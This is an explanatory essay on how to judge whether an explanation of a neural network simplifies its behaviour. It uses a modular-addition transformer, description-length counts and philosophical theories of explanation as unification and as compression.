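# How to tell whether an explanation of a neural network simplifies its behaviour

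## What is being explained, and why ask for simplicity?

People choose the structure of a neural network, such as the number and width of its layers, and a training procedure then sets its weights, the numbers the network uses to compute an output from an input. The intermediate results of this computation, which vary with the input, are called activations. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and read every activation and output, but usually still will not know why it answers as it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the field a strange science because its practitioners have exact measurements, perfectly repeatable experiments and complete knowledge of the lowest level of the system, yet still do not understand how the system works.

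A network's behaviour is how it maps a stated set of inputs to outputs. An explanation is a description of all or part of the network, offered as the reason for that behaviour. Researchers check explanations partly by comparing outputs and partly by intervention. In an intervention, they change an internal part of the network and run it again to see how the output changes. Removing a part is called ablation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, on either kind of test.

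Explanations take several forms. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that the researcher claims produces a given behaviour. A feature dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can name. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and only a few components should matter for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based decomposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) followed, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a small language model with 67 million weights. A stated algorithm is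 a procedure that the researcher writes down and claims the network carries out.

### A network that adds

The best-known stated algorithm is for a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 and 50 give 37. Both numbers run from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to try every one. The network trained on 30 per cent of them. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same 12,769 pairs, with about 3,830 for training and 8,939 for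 testing.

What Nanda and colleagues found inside was addition of angles. Space the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding two angles takes care of the wrapping by itself. The network does this on five circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the first layer of weights turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle of the network then combines them with a school identity (write w for 2πk/113):

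cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. In the last step each candidate answer c receives a score, a weighted sum over the five circles of cos(w(a + b − c)). Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single circle would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14 alone, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. Adding all five circles with equal weight gives that candidate about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

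### The copy that explains nothing

A rival account of the same network is a printout of all its weights, with instructions for running them. It passes every test of faithfulness because it is the network, so it gives the right output for every input, the right activations at every layer and the right response to every ablation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a close relative of this account the "straightforward explanation" of an output. It is the complete record of the network's computation on that input. Every network has one, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They accept it as a valid explanation but not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), rates it against a list of explanatory virtues. It does well on precision, accuracy, descriptiveness, power and falsifiability, but badly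 on being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if it would no longer work once its details were changed.

Faithfulness needs a second requirement, one that the copy fails. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it matters what one counts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that is sparse but worthless. It has a separate component for each input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is declared the only component that matters there. One leftover component is added so that everything sums to the original weights. The outputs are perfect, and each input uses exactly one component. On the adding network, covering all inputs this way would take 12,769 components, each used once. The result is effectively a table of answers, and one can build it without looking at how the network works.

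Their remedy is to require that the components which supposedly don't matter for an input can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without disturbing the output. That blocks the trick, because thousands of components built for other inputs would interfere if left in. Counting only the components used on one input is also an incomplete measure of simplicity, because it leaves out the complexity of the full set, which in this case is all of it.

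### Counting in bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in full in an agreed code. The most general kind of code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of 10,000 ones, which a very short program can print, and with the digits of π, which look patternless but also have a short program. A record of fair coin tosses almost never has a description much shorter than itself.

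A variant, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is a long random string and y is three times x, both are complex on their own, but K(y|x) is tiny because the program only has to multiply by three. Similarly, if the input is the adding network's weights, a very short program can reproduce the network's behaviour, because it only has to run the network. This is the copy problem again, and it is why we must also count the length of the explanation itself.

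K has two awkward properties. The first is that it depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Adding a compiler turns any program in one language into a program in another, and the compiler adds the same length for every x. That length is negligible for very long strings but may outweigh everything else for short ones. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a statement of the form "K of this object equals that number" does not mean much on its own.

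The second is that no program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first number whose complexity is at least m. That program would need a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ m bits to specify m. For large m this total is far less than m, which contradicts the number's complexity being at least m. In practice, people compute an upper bound by picking a code, or a compression program such as gzip, and counting the bits it uses. All the bit counts below are upper bounds of this kind.

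Real behaviour is seldom perfectly regular, so it is usually described with a two-part code, which states a general rule and then whatever the rule doesn't capture. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example of a series of astronomical observations, the first part contains the law of gravity and the settings of the observation, and the second contains the measurement errors. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis that minimises the total length of the two parts. A rule that is too loose leaves everything to the second part. Grünwald and Vitányi call it overfitting when the rule just repeats the data and leaves nothing to the second part.

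### What the adding network costs

One way to describe the adding network's behaviour is to list its answers in a fixed order. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂(113), or about 6.82, bits, so the full list of 12,769 answers takes roughly 87,100 bits.

The other way is to state the rule, (a + b) mod 113. This takes a few dozen bits in a code with short symbols for addition and remainder, or 72 bits as nine characters of ordinary program text. The difference between these two figures reflects only the language constant, whereas the gap between either one and 87,100 bits is meaningful because it remains under any sensible choice of language.

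Suppose next that the network gets 20 of the 12,769 inputs wrong. The rule then needs a list of exceptions. Identifying the 20 inputs takes about 212 bits, which is log₂ of the number of ways to choose 20 inputs from 12,769. Specifying the network's answers takes 20 × log₂(112), or about 136 bits, because ruling out the right answer leaves 112 possibilities for each input. The list takes about 348 bits in total, plus about 14 more to specify the number of exceptions if it is not agreed in advance.

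The weights, by contrast, take up more than seven million bits. The layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues report give about 226,700 weights, each commonly stored in 32 bits.

| Description of the behaviour | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | about 7,250,000 |
| Table of answers | about 87,100 |
| Rule with 20 exceptions | about 400 |
| Rule alone, if the network makes no errors | a few dozen |

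The network is about eighty times longer than a table of everything it does, and it would still be longer at one bit per weight. It is therefore a worse explanation of its own answers than the table, which lists them without any theory.

This counts only the network's answers, but the network also gives each of the 113 candidates a score for every input, and the answer is the candidate with the highest score. At 32 bits each, those 1.44 million scores would fill about 46 million bits, and the weights are a sixfold compression of them. Whether something simplifies therefore depends on what one has set out to explain, and so does how well the short account performs. According to Nanda and colleagues, a formula with the five cosines and five fitted coefficients captures 95 per cent of the variance in the scores, so a full account of the scores still needs extra bits for the other 5 per cent.

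The rule and its list of exceptions get gradually longer as the network makes more errors. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, in no particular pattern, the rule and exceptions would take about 14,700 bits, a sixth of the length of the table. Early in training, the network had memorised its 3,830 examples. If it guessed on the rest, the total would be around 72,000 bits, and using the rule would shorten the description very little. The task was as simple then as it was later, but the network's behaviour, which is what an explanation has to account for, was not yet simple.

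### Short, true of the network, and of use to a person

People who say they have explained a network usually mean that their explanation is short, that it is true of the network, and that it helps somebody understand the network. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Counting bits can test the claim that an explanation is short, but only relative to a vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary can matter more than the word "constant" suggests. For example, earlier work found that networks that multiply modulo 113, unlike those that add, seem to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to describing them with the frequencies natural to addition. With the corresponding frequencies for multiplication, the same kind of network also has a sparse description, in which it uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Parameter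 decomposition faces a similar difficulty, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

An explanation can be simple without being true to how the network works. The expression (a + b) mod 113 reproduces every output of a perfect adder but leaves out the circles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match of outputs behavioural faithfulness, and use "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The two differ even for this toy task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports earlier findings that some networks learn the "clock" method described above, that others learn a different one nicknamed "pizza", and that one network can hold several methods in parallel.

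Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the network's internals. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely fit a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula raised the loss (the measure of error used in training) by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing just the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

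This is unusually strong evidence, but the explanation doesn't capture everything in the trained network. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70 per cent, which shows that the five circles are enough to do the task. It also shows that the trained network's scores contain something extra, which makes them worse and which the explanation leaves out. Whether that counts as a failure of faithfulness depends on the measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts a broad class of these measures by which comparisons they make, how they assess the model's response to each, and how they combine the results into one number.

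Help to a person is the hardest of the three to pin down. A zip file is short and loses nothing, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, it's far from obvious that it gives anyone more understanding than the original file. One could try to measure help through prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with the explanations that language models give of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is meant as a test of truth, but an observer can also predict well from a false explanation. Someone wrongly told that the adding network carries digits the way children do at school, then subtracts 113 where needed, will still predict every answer correctly.

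They couldn't say, however, what happens when frequency 42 is deleted. For that they need the circles and enough trigonometry to use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say more generally that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to do with it. Nine characters of program text are best for somebody who only needs the network's answers, but somebody who plans to edit the weights will want the longer account.

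## Does explaining mean unifying many facts?

Philosophers of science have long tried to say what separates an explanation from a mere derivation. Much of that work starts from a model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. In their model, explaining something means deriving a description of it from premises that include a law of nature. For example, the law that copper expands when heated, together with the fact that somebody heated this piece of copper, explains why it expanded.

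Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation works poorly when the thing to explain is itself a law. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law of gases, since any conjunction implies its parts, but nobody learns anything from that derivation. Hempel and Oppenheim recognised this problem but had no solution. Their model also gives no reason to call the complete record of a network's computation a poor explanation.

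### Friedman counts facts

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, complained that Hempel never said why an explanation helps anyone understand. Hempel came closest when he said that the derivation shows the event was to be expected. But a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm without making the storm any easier to understand.

Friedman illustrates his answer with the kinetic theory of gases. Gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. They also obey Graham's law of diffusion and have particular heat capacities. The theory replaced these three separate brute facts with one, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. If it had explained only the Boyle-Charles law, Friedman says, it would have swapped one brute fact for another. But the same mechanics also explains the other two facts, the orbits of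 the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth. On this view, understanding is global. An explanation improves it by reducing the total number of facts that people have to accept without a reason, even if the remaining facts are as strange as quantum mechanics.

To make this precise, one has to say what counts as one fact. Joining four laws with "and" produces a single sentence, but that is no progress. Splitting is just as easy, because any statement S is equivalent to the pair "P" and "if P then S", where P is any consequence of S. Friedman therefore counts only pieces that scientists could accept independently, meaning that there are sufficient grounds for the piece which are not also sufficient grounds for the whole. A statement is "K-atomic", where K is the set of laws that scientists currently accept, if nobody can split it into such pieces. The size of a set of laws is the smallest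 number of K-atomic statements that say the same thing. A law then explains another if it meets these conditions:

1. The second law follows from the first.
2. Scientists could accept the second independently of the first.
3. Adding the first law to the set of all its independently acceptable consequences makes that set smaller, by the count just described.

The laws of mechanics unify facts because one statement replaces several, but a conjunction of four unrelated laws does not, because it still counts as four.

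Philip Kitcher published the standard objection to Friedman's definition in 1976. Roche and Sober describe it in *Explanation = unification* and agree that it refutes the definition as Friedman wrote it. The definition allows only K-atomic statements to explain. But physicists explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat by combining the Boyle-Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics. The two laws have separate evidence, so their conjunction isn't K-atomic, and the definition implies that it explains nothing.

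Most explanations in interpretability would also fail Friedman's definition. The account of the adding network would fail because it makes three claims that a researcher can check separately, about the first layer, the middle and the last step.

To fix this, Roche and Sober propose that the premises contain no idle non-logical terms. A term is idle if one could replace it with any other and still derive the conclusion. G is idle in the derivation of F from "F and G", so a conjunction still cannot explain its own parts. The gas example has no idle terms, so its explanation still counts.

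Roche and Sober's own objection to Friedman is harder to answer. Suppose a law implies two smaller laws. By Friedman's definition, it explains them for a scientist who has separate evidence for each. It doesn't explain them for a colleague whose only evidence is for the larger law, because for her the smaller laws aren't independently acceptable. Roche and Sober think that whether one law explains another can't depend on who has which evidence, and this seems right. The definition could instead require only that somebody could *possibly* have separate evidence, but then every law would split into independently acceptable pieces and no law would explain anything.

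The adding network has this problem. If it makes no errors, "The network answers (a + b) mod 113 on every input" is equivalent, given arithmetic, to the 12,769 lines of the table, and anyone can check a line by running the network once. The rule therefore splits into 12,769 independently acceptable parts, and Friedman's count doesn't distinguish it from the table. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a similar worry about generalisations in general. Roche and Sober quote Friedman's reply to him, that a generalisation whose cases people have tested directly is "just a summary of what we already know".

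That reply is partly right, since the rule only summarises the answers and contains nothing about circles. But the reply implies that the rule is explanatory for a researcher who has tried a sample of inputs and not for one who has tried them all. It also doesn't account for the rule being much shorter than the table, although their content is the same.

### Kitcher counts patterns

In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, which builds on a 1981 paper, Kitcher (1989) kept the idea of getting many conclusions from little, but changed what is counted to patterns of derivation. He argues that science advances understanding by using the same patterns repeatedly.

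An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions and a classification. The schematic argument is a series of sentences from a real argument, with some of the words replaced by dummy letters. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" (homozygous means having two copies) becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification specifies which sentences are premises and which follow from which.

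A set of patterns unifies better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more stringent those patterns are, meaning that they put tighter conditions on what counts as an instance. Without the stringency requirement, any two arguments could be treated as instances of a common pattern. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) illustrates this with Newtonian mechanics, in which a few laws cover planets, projectiles and tides, and only masses, positions, velocities and forces may fill the gaps in the patterns. Kitcher does not say how to weigh the three factors, and he allows that there may sometimes be no correct answer.

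The account of the adding network fits this scheme well:

1. The inputs are A and B.
2. On each of five circles, the network adds the angle of A to the angle of B.
3. A candidate answer scores highest if its own angle matches that sum on all five circles.
4. C is the only candidate that does.
5. So the network answers C.

A and B must be whole numbers from 0 to 112, and C must be the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. This one strict pattern gives 12,769 derivations.

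But trivial patterns can score just as well. The pattern "Whatever God wants happens; God wants P; therefore P" derives every fact. Kitcher replies that this pattern isn't stringent, because any statement can replace P. Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, doubts that this reply helps, because one can make the pattern more stringent by adding an irrelevant requirement, such as that God have white hair.

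Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives a more general version of the objection. For any good pattern, one can collect its conclusions and write a new pattern that derives each conclusion from itself, with filling instructions that admit only the collected sentences. The new pattern covers the same ground and is at least as strict. Kitcher anticipated this problem in 1981 and added a rule that a pattern is spurious if it could derive any sentence whatever once its filling instructions were loosened. The rule excludes "P, therefore P", but not "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon", because every conclusion of that pattern will still be about something bigger than the moon, however loose the instructions. The rule also excludes respectable arguments. Gijsbers's example is explaining that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only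 red roses. This argument has the logical form "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", which could yield any sentence if the restrictions were removed.

For the adding network, the spurious pattern is "the network answers C to A and B, therefore the network answers C to A and B", with the table of answers as its filling instructions. This single pattern yields 12,769 conclusions and is as strict as the pattern about circles, so Kitcher's three factors give no reason to prefer the circles. The table needs a new premise for each conclusion, whereas the pattern about circles uses the same few premises every time. Kitcher's score doesn't reflect this difference because he counts patterns of derivation, not the premises they use.

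### Schurz and Lambert charge for premises

In 1994, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert proposed an account of understanding in which premises count against unification. They start from everything a person or community believes, together with the inferences that person or community has mastered. They split the beliefs into their smallest relevant parts, so that several beliefs joined by "and" don't count as one. Some beliefs are basic, and others are assimilated, meaning they follow from the basic ones. On their account, to understand a phenomenon is to fit it into this body of knowledge so that the whole becomes more unified.

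Schurz describes how to calculate the gains and losses in unification. Each belief has a weight that reflects its complexity, and general or theoretical claims weigh more than particular observations. Adding a hypothesis to the basic beliefs counts as a loss equal to its weight, while adding an observation counts as no loss. Explaining an observation moves it from basic to assimilated, which counts as a gain equal to its weight. The gain is smaller if the explanation is merely probable or doesn't cite causes. A new law that explains only one observation produces a net loss, so it has to explain enough observations to make up for its own weight. Schurz and Lambert don't assign actual weights. If, for illustration, the rule for the adding network weighs as much as fifty of its answers, it produces a net gain once it explains fifty-one.

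This rules out the spurious cases. Deriving a fact from itself doesn't reduce the number of facts we must accept as basic. Appealing to God's wishes is worse, because each fact needs its own speculation about what God wanted, and each speculation requires us to assume more than the fact it explains.

It doesn't deal with the printout of the weights, though. Anyone can read a network's weights from a file, so they seem to count as observations, and basic observations carry no penalty, even when unexplained. Together with instructions for running the network, the weights assimilate all 12,769 answers. Adding the circles would then bring a penalty and no further gain, unless they also accounted for regularities in the weights themselves. Exempting observations from the penalty is reasonable in a science where measurements are hard to get and hypotheses are easy to invent. In interpretability,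 measurements are easy to get, and the printout consists entirely of them.

### Does a neural network have a unifying explanation?

Philosophers have argued about this since 2021, when Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher published *What is Interpretability?*. They examined four accounts of explanation, including Hempel's, and found that complexity is not a problem for any of them. For example, a valid derivation stays valid even with a million premises. They concluded that whether something is an explanation does not depend on its complexity or on the complexity of what it explains, and they called this the indefeasibility thesis.

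Their example was a system that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one of its ratings, they proposed listing the input, the weights that produced the output, and the law that the system assigns each image to its most probable class. This list is essentially the copy from the adding network, applied to a larger model.

Prasetya agrees about the four accounts but points out that they leave out Kitcher's, on which complexity does matter. For Kitcher, an explanation is better if it covers more kinds of phenomena and worse if it needs more kinds of premises. Prasetya finds the mammogram system strict enough, since only numbers that represent pixels can fill the gaps, but says it covers too few kinds of phenomena and needs too many premises.

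The argument about range is that the system classifies only breast tissue. That would be a fair objection to the network as a theory of breast tissue, but the dispute was over whether anyone can explain the network. A machine with one narrow job, such as the network that only adds, may have an explanation that unifies many facts.

The argument about premises does concern the network, since each of its very many weights is a separate premise. Prasetya allows one way to reduce their number, which is to find a smaller set of principles from which all the weights follow. That is more than an explanation of the network's behaviour needs. The adding network's answers are what needed explaining, and they follow from the circles even though its individual weights do not. Running the same weights on every image is also arguably a single pattern in Kitcher's sense. Prasetya sensibly rejects lumping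 the premises into one long conjunction as gerrymandering, but the argument then relies on Friedman's concern with brute facts rather than on Kitcher's theory. Prasetya does make a good case that a list of weights unifies very little. The wider conclusion, that AI systems in general have no unifying explanations, would require showing that nobody can find anything better than the list.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, accept that piling up facts about a network can make an explanation less unifying. Their first reply is that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations," and that derivations from a less unifying set merely advance understanding less. This fits ordinary usage but conflicts with Kitcher's theory, which requires an acceptable explanation to belong to the set of derivations that *best* unifies what scientists believe. Roche and Sober mention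 James Woodward's criticism that this requirement makes explanation winner-takes-all. One can share that criticism and side with Erasmus and Brunet, but only by giving up part of Kitcher's theory.

Their second reply is that unification is a property of theories, so one should look at the theory of neural networks as a whole. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, applies to many systems, and so do certain architectures. The architecture behind the mammogram system can also sort photographs into more than a thousand categories. Interpretability methods, such as approximating a network with a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests), also work across different networks.

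This is all true, but most of it is about how people build and study networks. The adding network had the same architecture and training procedure while it was memorising and after it had learned to add, so these can't by themselves explain why it got new sums wrong at first and right later. A decision tree comes closer because it describes a particular network's outputs, but a method can work on many networks without any one of its results being simple.

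In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, a preprint for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, Freeborn argues that both sides treat networks as if they were all alike. Some networks organise what they have learned around one structure, while others are a patchwork of local solutions. Freeborn expects a patchwork by default, partly because large networks can fit the same data in many ways and can even memorise random labels. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, which tend to produce local fits first. Once the network gets every training example right, the basic training objective does little to make it reorganise. A unified solution usually needs some continuing pressure towards simplicity and a subject matter with a simple regularity.

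The main evidence is the adding network itself. It was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Freeborn credits with pushing it out of memorisation. Freeborn contrasts this network with the language models studied by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that those models also did arithmetic, but with a "bag of heuristics", including neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range.

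The evidence is stronger for the network after the change than for the network before it. Researchers have traced the circles in detail, but the claim that the earlier network had a dedicated response for each memorised pair is mostly inferred from its failure on new pairs. That failure shows that the network lacked a working rule, but not how it stored its answers. Freeborn also shifts Kitcher's subject slightly, from what people understand through their theories to whether the network itself has a unified grasp of addition. Freeborn admits that the analogy is inexact, because a network doesn't derive conclusions from a body of accepted beliefs.

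Still, the case exposes a weakness in Prasetya's way of counting. The network has the same number of weights before and after it learns to add, so counting weights as premises leads to the same conclusion at both stages, even though the network's behaviour becomes far shorter to describe. How unifying an explanation can be depends on what the network has learned, which can't be determined from the number of weights.

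### Unifying without explaining, and explaining without unifying

Gijsbers argues that unification would be neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation even if we could measure it perfectly. If we leave aside the old puzzle of the flagpole and its shadow, where we can calculate either length from the other, his case against sufficiency rests on generalisations that happen to be true.

Suppose all we know about a town is a list of its inhabitants, the clubs they belonged to and whether they were bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. If the club was big enough, adding the generalisation "all members of the Rotary are bald" unifies the list by Kitcher's standard, and also by Schurz and Lambert's. But joining the Rotary didn't make its members bald. Kitcher can't reply that the generalisation isn't a law, because he defines laws as the general premises that appear in explanations,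 and this one appears in a good explanation of why no Rotary member belonged to the Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club.

The case depends on knowing very little about the town. With medical records, we could probably find a fact about hair that covers the same men and many others. But the same thing can happen with a network. Suppose a researcher copies 200 pairs from the training data into a notebook while the adding network is still memorising. The network gets all 200 right and nearly all the pairs outside the training data wrong. "It answers every pair in the notebook correctly" covers 200 facts in one sentence, but the notebook doesn't explain the correct answers, because writing another pair in it would not change the network's answer to that pair, whereas adding the pair to the training data would.

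Gijsbers disagrees with Schurz about whether explanation requires unification. Schurz holds that premises must need explaining less than what they explain. In his example, you see your colleague Peter fall past your third-floor window. Hearing that he was passing the fifth floor a second earlier doesn't help you understand the fall, but hearing that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet does. Gijsbers answers that if the test makes the fall probable, the fall can't be much more surprising than the test, and that people stop asking at that point because they have lost interest in going further.

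Schurz and Gijsbers also read the history of physics differently. Bohr's postulates of 1913 predicted the spectrum of hydrogen but clashed with classical mechanics, and Schurz says that most scientists therefore didn't find them a satisfying explanation. Gijsbers uses the example of Planck's light quanta, which accounted for the radiation of hot bodies but undid many connections that rested on the wave theory of light. Hardly anybody believed in the quanta at first, not even Planck. Gijsbers argues that if physicists had believed in them, they would have had a perfectly good explanation. On his view, unification gives people a reason to accept the premises, and whether the premises explain anything is a separate matter. Roche and Sober suspect a similar confusion between what makes a hypothesis credible and what makes it explanatory. Schurz has since moved somewhat towards his critics. He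 now treats unification as a typical virtue of explanations, alongside causality and expectability under laws, and says that none of these defines what an explanation is.

Roche and Sober also give the example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red, where the correct explanation gives each its own cause. A memorising network may be similar. If it stores a separate response for each training pair, the correct explanation of its answers is a long list, and any unifying explanation would be invented.

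## Is understanding the same as compression?

Friedman had trouble saying what counts as one fact, and Kitcher's rules let a table of answers pass as a single strict pattern. Counting bits avoids both problems, because joining statements with "and" or moving a table into the filling instructions doesn't save any bits. Some mathematicians and computer scientists go further and hold that understanding something is the same as having a short description of it.

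The best-known version of the idea that understanding is compression comes from Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) treats a theory as a computer program that outputs the facts it explains, and counts a smaller program as a better theory. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, but that the equation will be very complicated if the points are random. In 1932 the mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded that the word "law" becomes empty if laws may be as complicated as we like, because there is then always a law.

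Chaitin holds that a theory explains facts only to the extent that it is shorter than they are, measured in bits, and so, he says, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" Any set of facts can be printed by a program of the same size, but he doesn't count that program as a theory. Elsewhere, *On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin 2002) describes compression as explaining many facts with few assumptions, which is close to Friedman's view.

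By this standard, the table of the adding network's answers explains nothing, while the much shorter rule explains them very well. But length can also mislead. A training script produced the network from random weights, and for a network this small the script could fit in a few pages. On a machine that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the script and its random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices) will reproduce all seven million bits of the weights, which is an enormous compression with no loss. Anyone who reads the script learns where the weights came from but nothing about the circles. Changing only the number of passes through the training data makes the script produce the memorising network instead, which works quite differently even though its shortest known description is almost identical.

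### The student and the logician

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, applied the idea to people instead of theories. In his definition, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more information about it, of a kind useful in that context, from an accurate and shorter description. She needs a stored representation and a process for deriving the rest of the information from it. Wilkenfeld measures length by the two-part code of the MDL principle. He also requires some sense of which information matters. For example, someone who can list the fonts in a logic textbook has information about logic, but not the kind a logic teacher looks for.

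His main example is a true story about a fellow graduate student who had to prove in an exam that a system of logic was sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. To save time, the student memorised the entire proof, so forgetting even a trivial step would have left him lost. A seasoned logician remembers the rules of the system and that the proof works by induction on the length of a derivation (if all shorter derivations preserve truth, so does one that is a step longer), and she works out the rest. She would also get stuck if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she memorises far less and can derive far more of the proof from it.

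The amount a person can recite is therefore a poor guide to how well they understand a subject. Wilkenfeld thinks students who have just crammed could perhaps produce more facts about logic than he could, including a 20- or 30-step derivation he has never memorised.

One objection is that some compressions save memory but give no insight. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, for example, someone could learn a quick rule for that run and memorise the rest by rote. Wilkenfeld agrees that not every compression improves understanding. But he replies that the account concerns people, and that it would be very surprising if anyone could store a proof that way, although a computer could. He thinks the compressions people actually find useful mostly do bring understanding. Even storing patches of colour can help with a painting, since knowing that the next patch is probably blue matters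 for Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*.

This reply depends on a claim about psychology that has exceptions. Many people remember the lengths of the months by counting along their knuckles and the dips between them, where each month that falls on a knuckle has 31 days. The trick replaces twelve separate facts with one procedure and an exception for February. It is accurate, useful and suited to human memory, but it doesn't explain why August has 31 days. Wilkenfeld could answer that explaining why requires a different kind of information, which the knuckles don't generate. But then the requirement of usefulness excludes the case, not compression. He answers a similar complaint by arguing that generating one new consequence of a theory can't be equal to generating whole new proofs, so the ratio of what one stores to what one can produce must matter. That is a good reason to think compression is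 part of understanding, but not that it is all of it.

Suppose 22 data points lie near a quadratic curve, with some random error. A degree-ten polynomial follows them more closely and takes less space to record than the quadratic plus the exact error at each point. Wilkenfeld also accepts the awkward result that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those 22 points. The quadratic is better only for someone who also cares about further data.

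Interpretability researchers run into this problem whenever they test an explanation on a limited set of inputs. While the adding network was still memorising its training pairs, the rule (a + b) mod 113 already described its answers to those pairs briefly and accurately. By Wilkenfeld's definition, a researcher who looked only at those answers would have understood them very well, but the rule would have wrongly predicted the network's answers to most other pairs.

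### Kepler and the stenographer

Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare him with an imaginary stenographer who copies Brahe's tables in shorthand. Her copy is also much shorter, but it contains nothing new about the planets and doesn't help predict where Venus will be next month. The shorthand saves space because certain terms recur in the tables, and it would work on other texts with the same notation.

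Wilkenfeld's definition has difficulty here. Somebody who memorised the shorthand wouldn't understand the planets any better than somebody who memorised the original tables, but the definition implies that she would, because she could generate the same information from a shorter description.

Queloz and Beckmann take understanding a domain to mean having a mental model of it, an internal representation that preserves how the domain's parts depend on one another. Someone with such a model can make predictions, and doesn't have to store what they can predict. Compression, which Queloz and Beckmann call the "shadow" of the model, is therefore a result of understanding but not identical to it.

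A standard result of information theory links prediction to length: in an efficient code, an outcome assigned probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so expected outcomes take fewer bits to record than surprising ones. Someone with no idea how the adding network answers has to give all 113 candidates the same probability, and needs 6.82 bits per answer, as in the table. Someone who knows the rule and is 99 per cent sure of each answer needs 0.0145 bits per answer. If the network makes no errors, the full list takes about 185 bits, plus the bits for the rule. This is the two-part code again, with length L(M) + L(D|M) for a model M and data D.

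People mostly want to predict what they haven't seen yet. Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that the ultimate aim is to minimise

L(D_future|M) + λL(M)

where λ reflects how much weight one gives to simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set it high, and an ethnographer may set it low. Since nobody has future data, people use past data instead, at the risk of fitting accidents. With past data and λ = 1, this is the MDL principle. It also gives a better answer about the 22 points. The polynomial may be the shorter record of those points, but it will predict new ones badly, and prediction is what matters on this account.

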